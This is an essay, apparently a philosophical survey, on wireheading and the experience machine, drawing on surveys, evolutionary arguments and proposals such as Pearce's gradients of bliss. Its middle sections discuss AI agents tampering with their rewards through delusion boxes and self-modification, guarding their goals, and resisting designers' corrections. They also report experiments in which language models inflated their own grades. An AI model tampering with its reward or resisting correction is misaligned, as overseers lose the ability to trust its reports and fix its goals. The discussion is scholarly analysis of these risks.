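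In those versions about half the students wanted to stay, while fewer than a third of people accept a machine when they start out in reality. De Brigard attributes the difference to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things to remain as they are. If he is right, many people refuse Nozick's machine because they are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. The comparison is rough because, as Weijers notes, De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's original scenario. But Basil Smith (2011) tried a similar reversal on a more varied group in two countries, and 71% chose to stay in the machine.

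Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. Of 77 students, 55% thought Boris should choose the machine. In an earlier version of the survey, about 60% chose it for a Boris with this history and 48% for a Boris without it. That difference of about 12 percentage points could just about be due to chance. Asking about someone else may have had a larger effect than Boris's familiarity with the machine. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, discusses people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

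People may advise strangers more objectively. They may also forget that a stranger has a sister he would miss.

Weijers concludes that his fairest scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism. Stevenson (2018) reports in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that some hedonists go further and use results of this kind to claim that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism. That claim seems too strong, because 45% of the students still chose reality for Boris even though it would give him considerably less pleasure.

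### How many refusals are about threats

Someone might refuse the machine because it could break down and end her pleasure, which would worry a hedonist too, or because her children need her. Both reasons are about threats, so neither shows that reality is good for her in itself, and both should disappear in a secure world where everyone's children are safe.

Nozick imagined trustworthy aliens supplying an experience machine to anyone who wanted one, to exclude worries about whether it would work and about responsibilities to others. A reader who accepts this premise is already choosing in something like a world without external threats, but many readers don't accept it. In Weijers's survey, 34% of those who refused the machine rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction or fail to deliver the promised bliss. Others said things like "I can't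 because I have responsibilities to others".

A third of the 66 refusers is about 22 students. If all 22 were thinking of breakdowns or dependants, and would have plugged in without those worries, 44 of the 79 students (56%) would still have refused. This assumption favours the hedonist, because some of the 22 seem to have had other complaints, such as that life in the machine would hold no surprises. If the six or so students who disliked the two-year breaks had also changed their minds, 48% would still have refused. Threats may therefore account for a large minority of the refusals, but probably not for most of them.

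Philosophers are no better at setting such worries aside. In Löhr's study, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality ignored part of the scenario or added to it, compared with 39% of other people. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", and another said his girlfriend would be sad.

Hindriks and Douven's short description, as Buscicchi quotes it, doesn't mention dependants, so a mother could refuse because of her children without breaking the rules. Some of the 71% who refused may therefore have had nothing against the machine itself. When Hindriks and Douven offered people an experience pill instead of the machine, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%.

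The pill is the closest thing in these studies to wireheading, because it changes how people feel without giving them a false world. It may be popular because people object to losing touch with reality, or because someone on the pill can still notice a fire or a crying child. The pill removes both the illusion and much of the danger, so researchers can't tell from the result which of them people minded. To separate the two, they would need to offer a pill that left its users in the real world but unable to respond to it, with a guarantee that nobody would come to harm. That pill would be much closer to an electrode in a secure world.

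De Brigard's prisoners were probably also reacting to a threat, but in their case a frightening reality made them stay in the machine. The imaginary artists had no such reason to stay, yet half of them turned down what was presumably a more pleasant life than their own, which is hard to explain by fear for their safety.

### Bias or attachment

The artists are a problem for hedonists as well as for Nozick. If only pleasure mattered to them, they should have gone to Monaco. Hedonists can reply that status quo bias turned them against the more pleasant life, just as it turns people against the machine in Nozick's version. But it isn't obvious that bias explains why they stayed. Smith suggested that people want to keep their existing relationships, and Weijers notes in *Experience machine experiments* (2018) that this could be a rational choice for their own good.

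This explanation doesn't fully support Nozick either, because the relationships the students wanted to keep in De Brigard's story were simulated. Some people may care more about continuing the life they know than about whether it is real. That preference isn't hedonistic, since the life they know may not be the most pleasant one available.

Reversing the choice in this way doesn't work for a bare electrode. People can imagine that their jobs and marriages have been simulated, but they can't imagine that they have been wireheads all along, because they have plainly experienced things other than pleasure. So even if status quo bias explains much of the reluctance to enter the machine, it may not explain the reluctance to give up all activity for pleasure. Hedonists also suspect other biases. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion, and points to the online world Second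 Life, whose users find meaning in simulated experiences.

Some philosophers compare two whole lives that feel exactly the same, so that the choice doesn't involve leaving one's present life. In one, a woman writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, while in the other she only seems to, inside a machine. Hedonism implies that the lives are equally good for her, but most people think the real one is better. When Richard Rowland (2017) asked people which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, more than 90% chose the one in contact with reality. But he didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, which makes the figure much weaker evidence against hedonism.

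Buscicchi thinks these comparisons have a deeper fault, which he calls the Freebie Problem. When two lives contain the same pleasure, a person can choose the real one without giving up any pleasure. Even someone who was almost certain that hedonism was true would choose it, in case hedonism was false. Her choice doesn't show that she would give up any pleasure for reality. The same problem affects a comparison between a wirehead and an equally happy woman with friends and a garden. To learn how much the friends and the garden matter, we would have to ask how much pleasure she should give up for them, which is similar to Nozick's original question.

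Moral judgements can also distort judgements about well-being. People may prefer a real scientist's life to a simulated one partly because a real scientist may cure somebody. In an experiment by Sven Nyholm, 182 undergraduates read about a doctor who finds his work upsetting but fulfilling, and rated how far they agreed that he was happy. The average rating was 4.63 out of 7 when he worked in a Red Cross hospital and 3.54 when he worked in a Nazi death camp, although the descriptions of his feelings were the same. If disapproval of the Nazi doctor affected answers about his happiness, disapproval of an idle wirehead may also affect answers about the wirehead's well-being. Much of the reason for that disapproval would be gone in a secure world where nobody needs the wirehead's help.

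### Did evolution make us distrust idle pleasure?

The remaining reply is that people would dislike wireheading even if nothing were wrong with it. Silverstein's explanation is that each of us learns, over a lifetime, to value reality because deception usually makes us unhappy. Buscicchi thinks this can be only part of the explanation, because a person motivated solely by pleasure would accept the machine. An evolutionary explanation traces the dislike to causes that precede any individual's life.

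1. Ancestors who were content to lie about enjoying themselves were easier to kill and worse at finding food, so they left fewer descendants.
2. As a result, people today would distrust idle pleasure whether or not it was bad for them.
3. If people would have a feeling whether or not it was accurate, the feeling is not evidence.
4. So discomfort about wireheading is no evidence that wireheading is bad for anyone.

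The argument is attractive in a secure world because the dangers that once made the distrust useful are gone.

The first two steps are less certain than they sound. Our ancestors had no electrodes, and most of their pleasures came from things like eating, sex and company. They would rarely have met a strong pleasure that came from doing nothing, so a special distrust of it had little chance to evolve. Yudkowsky suggests a different history in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Selection favoured creatures that left descendants, but it produced creatures that want many other things for their own sake, such as friendship, beauty and the answers to puzzles. Somebody with all these desires would be reluctant to wirehead even if she had no special distrust of pleasure, because she would have to give up most of what she cares about.

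The hedonist would then have to say that evolution also discredits our belief in the value of friendship and knowledge. This is a bigger claim, and it threatens our belief that pleasure is good, since enjoying food and hating pain also helped our ancestors reproduce. We would have come to treat pleasure as good and pain as bad whether or not they really were. Sharon Street, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), applies this kind of doubt even to the badness of pain. If step 3 is sound, it removes the evidence for premise 1 as well as the evidence against it.

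A hedonist needs some reason to treat pleasure differently from friendship and knowledge. The most promising one is Sinhababu's claim that we learn the goodness of pleasure by introspection. Suppose a man burns his hand. It seems strange to tell him that he thinks the pain is bad only because his ancestors avoided fires, when he can feel how bad it is. If he perceives its badness directly, evolution explains why he has pain but doesn't discredit his judgement about it. Our judgements that friendship and knowledge are good couldn't be defended in the same way.

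This position is coherent, but it now depends mostly on introspection. If introspection can't show that pleasure is good, the evolutionary argument damages hedonism as much as its rivals. Carlsmith's doubts about direct access therefore matter here too. Evolution would have strongly convinced the man with the burned hand that his pain was bad, even if he perceived no fact about value. If we let his conviction settle the question, we have to do the same for a mother who is equally convinced that it matters whether her child is real.

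An egoist faces a further difficulty, because special concern for oneself is among the easiest attitudes to explain by natural selection. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have used an evolutionary argument against egoism for this reason. Someone who distrusts her dislike of the electrode because it helped her ancestors survive should also distrust the feeling that her own pleasure counts for more than anyone else's. She would then be closer to the utilitarian view, which requires her to provide for everyone else before she plugs in.

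## Judging the choice by the aims one has now

A person can refuse wireheading without deciding whether hedonism is true. According to what Derek Parfit called the present-aim theory, a choice is rational when it best serves the aims the chooser has at the time. If that is right, a father who wants above all to bring up his daughter should refuse, even if wireheading would be the best thing for him.

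The present-aim theory sometimes favours wireheading. Someone who wants only to feel good, and who has nothing to fear, should accept it. The answer depends on whether a person's aims are about the world or about reward. The father's aim is about the world, because he gets what he wants only if he really brings his daughter up. If his aim were about reward, the right feeling would satisfy it, whatever the cause. In ordinary life the two aims lead to much the same behaviour, since the easiest way to feel that a child is healthy is usually to keep the child healthy. They lead to different choices when someone offers a parent a device that produces the feeling directly.

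Much of the detailed work on this conflict concerns artificial agents, because a designer can specify such an agent's aims exactly.

### Why an aim about the world counts against wireheading

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption. An agent is more likely to reach a goal if its later versions pursue the same goal. A system trying to cure malaria will probably never find the cure if it makes itself content with anything. Omohundro allows that some systems would want to change their goals. A person whose main wish is to want less might be a human example.

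The essay *AI prediction case study 5* objects that this argument needs more assumptions. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, then humans should show the same tendencies, and mostly they don't. People rarely maximize anything consistently, and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. This is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent system will guard its goals, but a weaker objection to the claim that doing so would be rational. People can act against their own aims, as a man does when he gambles away the money he meant to save for a house.

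Tomasik compares two programs that could each rewrite their own reward-reporting code so that it always reports the maximum. The first program's goal is a high reported reward, and the rewrite is the quickest and surest way to get it. The second has a goal in the outside world. It predicts that it would stop working towards that goal after the rewrite, which would be a disaster by its present standards, so it should take care not to make the rewrite by accident. Tomasik thinks the difference is roughly whether an agent evaluates an action by the standards it has before acting or by those it will have afterwards. He calls the argument speculative and says he has heard of real AI systems that wireheaded themselves.

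Tomasik applies the same reasoning to people. In his example, a parent's aims form a weighted sum in which her own happiness counts for 1, the happiness of each of her two children for 0.5, her brother's for 0.5, her spouse's for 0.3 and her best friend's for 0.1. An experience machine would satisfy her aim for her own happiness but not her aims for the others, because she would no longer be around to look after them. He concludes that plugging in would lower her total, as she now judges it.

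Whether the parent should accept the machine depends on how much happiness she would gain and how much her family would lose. Suppose everyone in the example has a happiness of 10, so that the total is 29. The machine would raise the parent's happiness to 20, but without her the children and her spouse would fall to zero. The total would then be 26, so she should refuse. If the machine could raise her happiness to 30, the total would be 36, and she should accept even though her family would suffer. Having aims about other people doesn't guarantee that someone will refuse, but it means the machine must offer them more happiness before they should accept.

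Security changes the total more than a better device does. If her family would stay at 10 without her, perhaps because reliable machines would look after them, even the weaker device brings the total to 39. She should then accept it, although almost two-thirds of the weight in her aims is on other people.

But many people's aims don't have this form. A father who only wants his children to be happy can leave the work to anyone competent, but if he wants to bring them up himself, even a perfect nanny can't do that for him. Tomasik mentions that people in the machine would no longer be creating "real" art or knowledge, and people often want to do these things themselves too. Like a hockey player's wish to play, such aims can remain even when everyone is perfectly safe.

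### Whether people only want reward

A sceptic might say that nobody really has aims about the world. Brains learn from reward, so whatever people seem to want, what they actually want must be the reward that comes with it.

The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* shows why this doesn't follow by describing an agent that acts on its desires, all of which concern things in its model of the world. A "demon" watches how much reward the agent gets and keeps adjusting the desires to match. Together, the agent and the demon maximize reward, but the agent itself just pursues what it desires.

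People may be somewhat like this, in that reward can shape what they want without becoming the thing they want. Silverstein's student came to want philosophy for its own sake because she had enjoyed it, but when she works she thinks about the problem in front of her.

This is only a possibility, and people surely also have some aims about reward. Someone who takes a painkiller for a headache wants the feeling to change and doesn't much care how. Most people would have to weigh both kinds of aim before deciding about the electrode, and Tomasik's sum at least shows that they can disagree about the weights.

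### The delusion box

The clearest case for wireheading by present aims is the formal one in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), which describes a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a setting for the box, which can change the observation sent by the environment before the agent receives it. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward at every step, whatever is going on outside.

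*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) summarizes their argument that such an agent would use the box. Rewards run from 0 to 1. The agent is unsure whether the box exists and assigns a probability *P* that it does. Without the box, it expects an average reward of *r*, which is less than 1.

If the agent tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Using the box is therefore worth at least *P*. If the agent ignores the box, it gets *r* in the case where the box exists. Where the box doesn't exist, the argument generously allows that the agent might get the full reward of 1. Ignoring the box is therefore worth at most

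*rP* + (1 − *P*).

Using the box is certain to be better when *P* is greater than this, which happens when

*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

For an agent that ordinarily gets 0.8, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If that agent is 90% sure that the box exists, using it is worth at least 0.90 and ignoring it at most 0.82. If it is only 70% sure, the figures are 0.70 and 0.86, and the bounds don't show which choice is better. An agent that already gets 0.99 would need to be about 99% sure. But the agent can explore until it is nearly certain, so even a very successful one would eventually use the box.

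The probability threshold for favouring the box is also higher than it needs to be. It is based on the assumption that an agent would do perfectly without the box in any world where the box doesn't exist, which is unlikely if the agent gets only 0.8 elsewhere.

Ring and Orseau argue that some agents with other goals would use the box too. One seeks a goal, such as reaching the top of a mountain, but it judges success by its observations, so a convincing view from the summit counts as getting there. Another tries to predict what it will observe next, and the box can make its observations very easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge has less reason to use the box, because it looks for observations it didn't expect and can learn little from ones it chose itself. Ring and Orseau write these arguments formally, but Hibbard points out that they aren't complete proofs.

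An agent's aim depends on what it counts as success, not on how its goal is described. In the mountain example, if the agent counts having the right view as success, its aim is about what it sees rather than about the world, even if its goal is described as "reaching the summit".

This argument does not depend on pleasure or hedonism. It shows that wireheading would be rational for an agent whose final aim is reward, but it does not give anyone a reason to have that aim.

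### Caring about dogs in another room

Hibbard begins his answer to the delusion box with the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. He cares about their happiness, and he judges it using an understanding of the world that he has built from his observations. He therefore wants to avoid any delusion that would stop him from knowing how they really are.

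He proposes giving artificial agents aims of this kind. The agent first uses its experience to build a model of its environment, and then uses the model to work out how good things are. The model must take account of the agent's actions as well as its observations.

Suppose a machine aims to keep a greenhouse warm and assigns a value of 1 if the greenhouse is warm and 0 if it isn't. If it lit the stove, the thermometer would read 20 degrees and the machine would be 95% sure that the greenhouse was warm. If it left the stove unlit and set a delusion box to show 20 degrees, the reading would be the same, but the machine would know that it had produced the reading itself and might be only 30% sure that the greenhouse was warm. By its present aims, lighting the stove has an expected value of 0.95 and using the box has an expected value of 0.30, so it lights the stove.

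An agent like this can still enjoy an illusion. Hibbard says that a film on television deludes his observations, but he knows it is make-believe and so doesn't revise his view of the real world. A secure person could likewise spend an evening in a simulation without giving up her aims about the world, as long as she remembered it was a simulation and came out afterward.

The proposal has limits, most of which Hibbard states himself. He demonstrates it with two simple examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents would avoid delusion. A designer also can't know in advance what a machine's model will look like, so she has to describe what she wants the machine to care about, perhaps with text and pictures, and hope that something in the model matches. If nothing does, the agent fails or has to keep searching. An agent with a bad model will also have simpler problems than wireheading,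 like the man in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard 2013) who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

Hibbard's argument is strongest against wireheading that creates false beliefs, but wireheading need not do that. A wirehead could know exactly how his dogs were doing. If a neighbour fed and walked them, and they liked the neighbour just as much as him, his concern for their happiness would give him no reason to refuse wireheading. To have one, he would need another aim, such as wanting to walk them himself.

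### Rewriting the aims themselves

The delusion box changes what an agent observes but not its aims. An agent might instead change its aims so that whatever happens satisfies them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues ask when an agent would choose to do this.

One example is a program that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It gets rewards for making legal moves and winning. The program discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move, and the command replaces its goal with one that gives every situation the top score. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

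A "hedonistic" agent judges each future situation by the aims it will have at that time. Despite the name, it need not feel any pleasure. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present aims, but assumes it will keep behaving as it does now, even after a change that would alter its behaviour. A "realistic" agent also judges by its present aims, but correctly predicts how such a change would affect its behaviour.

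Invented numbers show how much these agents differ. Suppose the program gives each step 90% of the weight of the step before, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. If it plays well, it averages 0.6 per step, which is worth 6. After using the command, it would have no reason to play well and would average only 0.1 by its old standard, which is worth 1.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing its goal | What it does |
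|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent's two figures are equal because it expects to play the same moves in both cases. It has no motive for replacing its goal, but nothing stops it from doing so, and it might damage itself without seeing why that matters. The hedonistic agent has a strong motive to replace its goal. Everitt and colleagues say that, at worst, it would then care only about surviving to keep enjoying its deluded rewards. They prove that a realistic agent will make only harmless changes to itself, provided it knows what the changes would do.

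The proof doesn't cover the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues note that their realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program to get high rewards for games the agent hadn't won. Tampering serves the agent's aim if that aim is a high reported reward.

A person can therefore guard her aims carefully and still be rational to wirehead. Suppose a woman wants only pleasure. She refuses any treatment that might make her care about politics or her neighbours, because it would distract her. When she is safe and someone offers her a reliable electrode, she accepts it because it serves the same aim. The realistic way of choosing protects whatever aims a person already has, so a woman who wanted to write a history of Portugal would refuse the electrode.

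### What trained systems do

Two recent experiments gave AI systems some control over their own rewards. Tampering was the best way to get reward in only one of them.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

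In the control condition, the reward depended on an outside measure of the answer's quality. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the self-grading condition, the grade was the reward. The models received the same request for a grade in the honest and self-grading conditions, so comparing the two shows how much of any exaggeration comes from rewarding it.

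When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, but its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Its self-grades on summaries exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. So more than half of the exaggeration occurred without any reward for it, and the reward seems to account for the other 0.37. On film reviews, the gap under self-grading was only about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but still got about 75% of the answers right.

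Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is the best policy for an agent that can always get the maximum reward by tampering and always expects less reward from doing the task. This case is essentially the delusion box with *P* equal to 1. In their self-grading condition, nothing rewarded a good summary, so the bad summaries are unsurprising.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a case in which neglecting the task was a mistake even when judged by reward alone. The agents moved around a small grid, where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three artificial needs that grew over time. The needs were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. No agent could get more than 0.75 reward from its needs in one attempt. Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

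Without the reset action, 71 of 80 training runs produced an agent that solved the task, compared with 2 of 80 when the action was available. On a second task, all 20 runs without the action succeeded, and none of the 20 with it did.

Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first task and found that an agent that reset its needs once or twice and then went on to the goal would have scored at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents scored about 0.7. Their behaviour stayed close to random and didn't become compulsive resetting. In one setting they used the reset on about 6% of steps, less than half as often as an agent acting purely at random would have. Metoyer suggests that almost any behaviour was enough to keep the needs low, so the rare reward for reaching the goal had little influence on what the agents learned. He didn't test this explanation. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored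 performance on the task in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3.

These results show that a reward within a system's reach can stop it from learning the task, which is worrying for anyone who trains AI systems. But they provide little evidence about whether wireheading is a rational choice. Africa and Ting's models gave higher grades because training strengthened the outputs that came before high rewards. That could happen to a model that had no aims and never compared the alternatives. Metoyer's agents did badly even at getting reward, so their behaviour can't show that wireheading is rational for an agent that wants reward. The agents resemble Tomasik's example of a light-seeking robot that presses against a lightbulb for ever because it is too simple to do anything else.

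Both experiments also trained the systems on the tampered reward. The present-aim theory is about someone who understands the offer and decides before the reward can change her. To test that case, a researcher would need to take an agent with a known aim about the world and let it decide about the device before any training on what the device provides.

### The later self's approval

A man who has never tried heroin might refuse it because he wants to finish training as a carpenter and stay close to his brother. If he took it, he might soon care more about heroin than about his training or his brother. Judged by his present aims, he is right to refuse, because he can see that the drug would make him stop pursuing them.

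The main objection is that this gives too much weight to what he wants now and too little to how he would feel afterwards. Suppose the drug were harmless and its effect permanent, as a defender of wireheading imagines. He would be glad of the change every day for the next fifty years. He would never regret his decision, and he might pity the carpenter he nearly became.

The obvious reply is that approval produced by a change is not evidence of whether the change was good. If a pill's only effect were to make people glad they had taken it, everyone who took it would recommend it, even though it would be worthless. Similarly, electrical stimulation strong enough to absorb a person completely would probably make him approve of it whether his new life was good or bad.

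Unlike someone who wireheads, a woman who moves to the country may decide after a year that she made a terrible mistake. Because she could have disliked it, her happiness there is some evidence that she chose well.

A defender of wireheading can apply the same reply to the man's present aims. His upbringing produced his love of carpentry, and he would probably defend it whatever its real value. If the question is what is good for him, his present disapproval may be no better as evidence than his later approval. This is a fair point, but the present-aim theory doesn't treat his aims as evidence of what is good. It says that he should act on them because they are what he wants and he is the one deciding. The reply removes a reason for wireheading but doesn't prove that he would be worse off as a wirehead.

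The theory would be more troubling if it told people never to change. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers if they tried to correct a badly chosen goal, and in some cases would turn itself into an agent that no longer learned. The human equivalent would be a teenager who wants only to be popular and avoids any book that might make him care about something else, and it seems odd to call him a model of rationality.

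Most people have wider aims than this. Besides wanting particular things, they want to find out what is worth wanting. Someone with that further aim has a reason to read the book, because it might show her something she had missed, but she has no similar reason to accept the electrode. The current would make her content with its effects even if she had been right about everything before, so it could correct her mistakes only by luck. She might still try a short session to learn what the pleasure was like if she could be sure, as she couldn't be with heroin, that it would leave her free to judge it afterwards.

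John David Pressman, who writes about AI, uses heroin to show that people can resist a reward they know how to get. In his account, when heroin was new, many people thought it might bring a utopian age of pleasure. They later discovered that it caused dependence and stopped people from working, so they made laws and customs against it. This history is doubtful, since the manufacturer, Bayer, first sold heroin as a cough medicine. But his main point still holds, because most people now fear heroin without having tried it, having learned from what happened to others. He hopes that AI systems could similarly learn to distrust easy rewards before they are clever enough to seek them out.

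People learned mostly that heroin does harm, and that lesson might not carry over to a harmless device in a world where nobody had to work. Hibbard's two reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict are that he would stop valuing his health and his relationships with his wife and other people close to him. A secure world with good medicine could protect his health even if he stopped valuing it, but it couldn't maintain his marriage for him, so if he wants that marriage now, he still has a reason to refuse the device.

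His great-grandchildren might grow up with safe stimulation always available and never come to care much about anything else. Their present aims would then favour the electrode, and on the present-aim theory it would be rational for them to accept it, just as it was rational for him to refuse.

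## Proposals to raise pleasure and keep agency

People who grow up with safe stimulation always available might have an option besides constant bliss and a life like ours. Medicine or genetic engineering could make them far happier while their moods still rose and fell with events, so they would still care how things turned out. The British philosopher David Pearce has argued for this since his 1995 online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*. He wants to abolish suffering throughout the living world, and he thinks people can do it without becoming wireheads.

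In 2005 the Dalai Lama told a congress of neuroscientists that he would be the first patient if an electrode could free him from negative emotions without risk and "without impairing intelligence and the critical mind". Pearce opens his essay *Wirehead Hedonism* with this remark, and in his own proposal he tries to meet the Dalai Lama's condition.

### Raising the whole range

According to Pearce, anger, fear and disgust each helped our ancestors respond to a different kind of trouble. An animal that felt equally good whatever happened would have had no motive to run from a leopard. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) raises the same objection to stimulating the brain directly with an electrode, which he argues is incompatible with critical insight because it is "uniformly rewarding". But he thinks moods can guide us just by being better or worse than one another,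 even if none of them is unpleasant.

In the interview *The Future of Sentience* (Plausible Futures, 2021), Pearce places present moods on a scale from −10 to 10. He suggests that a contrast between "the sublime and the merely wonderful" could replace the one between pleasure and pain. The simplest version adds the same amount to every mood. Adding 80, for example, would make moods run from 70 to 90.

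| Event | Mood now | Mood after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner with a friend | 6 | 86 |
| A walk in the rain | −2 | 78 |
| A hand on a hot stove | −9 | 71 |

Both columns have the same order and the same gap of 15 between the dinner and the stove. A man with the higher moods would still have a motive to pull his hand off the stove, even though touching it would feel better than anything he feels today.

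Pearce sometimes imagines a narrower range than this. In an online discussion, he describes a mature heaven with moods from 90 to 100, which is half the present width. Fitting today's moods into that range would mean halving each one and adding 95. Their order would stay the same, but the gap between the dinner and the stove would shrink to 7.5, and the brain would have to respond just as reliably to a smaller difference. Pearce is confident that it could. In a passage that makes up Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (2016), he claims that finely graded well-being could carry information at least as well as pain does now, but he doesn't demonstrate it.

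Pearce's best-known living example is Jo Cameron, a retired schoolteacher with two rare mutations who never feels anxious, depressed or in pain. For decades she thought she was ordinary. Her life suggests that a person can get by without suffering, but Pearce admits that she isn't an ideal case. Her mutations also impair her body's detection of injury, so her case can't show that a small drop in happiness would protect people as pain does. People with unusually cheerful temperaments may be better evidence, since their bodies still detect injury. According to Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, they may already live closer to gradients of bliss, except when they feel severe pain. That exception limits the evidence, because a cheerful person who snatches her hand from a stove is probably still acting on pain.

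Pearce also says that raising someone's usual mood wouldn't require her to change her present values, relationships or preferences (*The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce and Joy, 2025, an interview with the same title as the manifesto). This is true of the choices in the table, but less true of choices that affect how long she lives.

Pearce's reform would give people stronger reasons to deal with any threats that remained, because happier people have more to lose by dying. For example, a man who counts only pleasure might have 10,000 days left at an average mood of 1, for a total of 10,000 units. A climb would make one day 8 units better but has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing him. The risk lowers his expected total by 2 units, so he should go. If every mood went up by 80, his remaining days would total 810,000 units. The climb would still add 8 units, but the risk would lower his expected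 total by 162, so he should stay at home.

### Wireheading by rotation

Raising anyone's mood for long is difficult because people tend to return to their set point. In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson tries to overcome this. He first distinguishes three kinds of euphoria, based on his study of how drugs affect people. Fast euphoria is the energetic pleasure of exercise, stimulants or expecting something wonderful. Slow euphoria is the relaxed pleasure of a hug or an opioid. Spiritual euphoria depends on how a person sees life as a whole, and people seek it through philosophy, meditation and psychedelic drugs.

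He then turns to the feedback behind the set point, citing a statistical model in which mood wanders at random while a steady pull draws it back to a personal baseline. If we leave out the randomness and take one day at a time, the model comes to roughly this:

change in mood = *k* × (baseline − mood)

The number *k* measures how strong the pull toward baseline is. If good news lifts a woman to 8, and she has a baseline of 2 and a *k* of 0.3, her mood falls to 6.2 the next day and to about 3 after five days.

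The same feedback produces tolerance in drug users and, when they stop, the opposite of the effect they wanted. Too much of a calming drug leads to lasting anxiety, and too much of a stimulant leads to lasting low mood.

Removing the feedback altogether would create another problem, because fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person is doing at the time. Gómez-Emilsson points to methamphetamine users who repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. They may also stop identifying with their future selves and so see no point in saving for retirement. Someone who could stay in that state forever without side effects might never do anything else.

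His solution is to keep the feedback and redirect it. Each euphoria would gradually become harder to feel, but it would make a different one easier. Link and Leona, his two imaginary wireheads, wake up full of energy and work hard. In the afternoon they become creative and spiritual, and at night they relax completely, which restores their energy. They never stay in one state long enough to become fixated on it, and each kind of pleasure has most of the day to recover. When one euphoria fades, they move to the next, so they don't have to feel bad in between.

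Nobody has built anything like this, and Gómez-Emilsson expects the research to cost billions of dollars. His own data offer limited support. He analysed mood reports from hundreds of thousands of social network users, who chose from 176 words to describe how they felt. Those who chose "blessed", "blissful" or "loved", or who gave religious or spiritual reasons for their mood, tended to stay in positive moods for longer than the usual pull would predict, so some people may escape it for a while. But the reports don't show that an engineer could make one kind of euphoria lead to another, and Gómez-Emilsson doubts that spirituality would work for everyone.

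The rotation also differs from Pearce's gradients because it doesn't depend on events. Link's mood changes in the afternoon because he has been energetic for hours, whether his day has gone well or badly. If he has offended a friend at lunch, he can't learn that from the change. Gómez-Emilsson wants his wireheads to have an accurate picture of their physical and social surroundings, so besides the rotation, they would need moods that respond to events.

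This difference matters once nothing threatens Link. He may no longer need moods that warn him of trouble, but safety would not cure tolerance, which arises inside his own brain. A hedonist could therefore have a reason to rotate pleasures even in a perfectly safe world. That reason would disappear if direct stimulation never lost its effect, as Pearce claims. Fixation, the other danger, is bad for a hedonist only if it reduces her later pleasure.

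### Bostrom's solved world

Link and Leona have jobs, but they might not if machines did everything better, and it is hard to see what they would do instead. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort serves no practical purpose and people can redesign their own natures. Hammerton (2024) gives some of Bostrom's examples in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*. Tiny robots could condition your body while you slept, and a machine could edit new skills into your brain, so you would not need to exercise or study.

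This condition is stronger than safety, because a person has no reason to work even for her own future pleasure if machines would do the work better. If wireheading is ever rational for a hedonist, it should be rational under this condition.

Bostrom is fairly optimistic about life in such a world. He finds value in it in five layers, starting with pleasure.

1. Hedonic valence is how good an experience feels.
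2. Experience texture is what the experience is like apart from that, as when someone admires a painting or understands a proof.
3. Autotelic activity is activity that people do for its own sake, such as walking a dog.
4. Artificial purpose comes from goals that people adopt to give themselves something to strive for, such as climbing a mountain without using a helicopter.
5. Sociocultural entanglement gives people reasons to act through their ties to others and to traditions. A woman might be the only one who can carry out her grandmother's last request.

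A person who found the other four layers worthless would still have the first. In *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats this as a limit on how badly things could go, because anyone who couldn't think of anything to do could live in perfect bliss. Bostrom asks readers not to dismiss that outcome as squalid, because a wirehead could walk through the woods at sunrise with the joy of a new parent and the excitement of a scientist on the edge of a discovery.

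Alexander says that if bliss still seemed meaningless to her, engineers could also add a feeling of meaning, which he calls "wireheaded-meaning". People often describe a drug trip or a mystical vision as the most meaningful experience of their lives, so the brain can evidently produce the feeling without any achievement to justify it.

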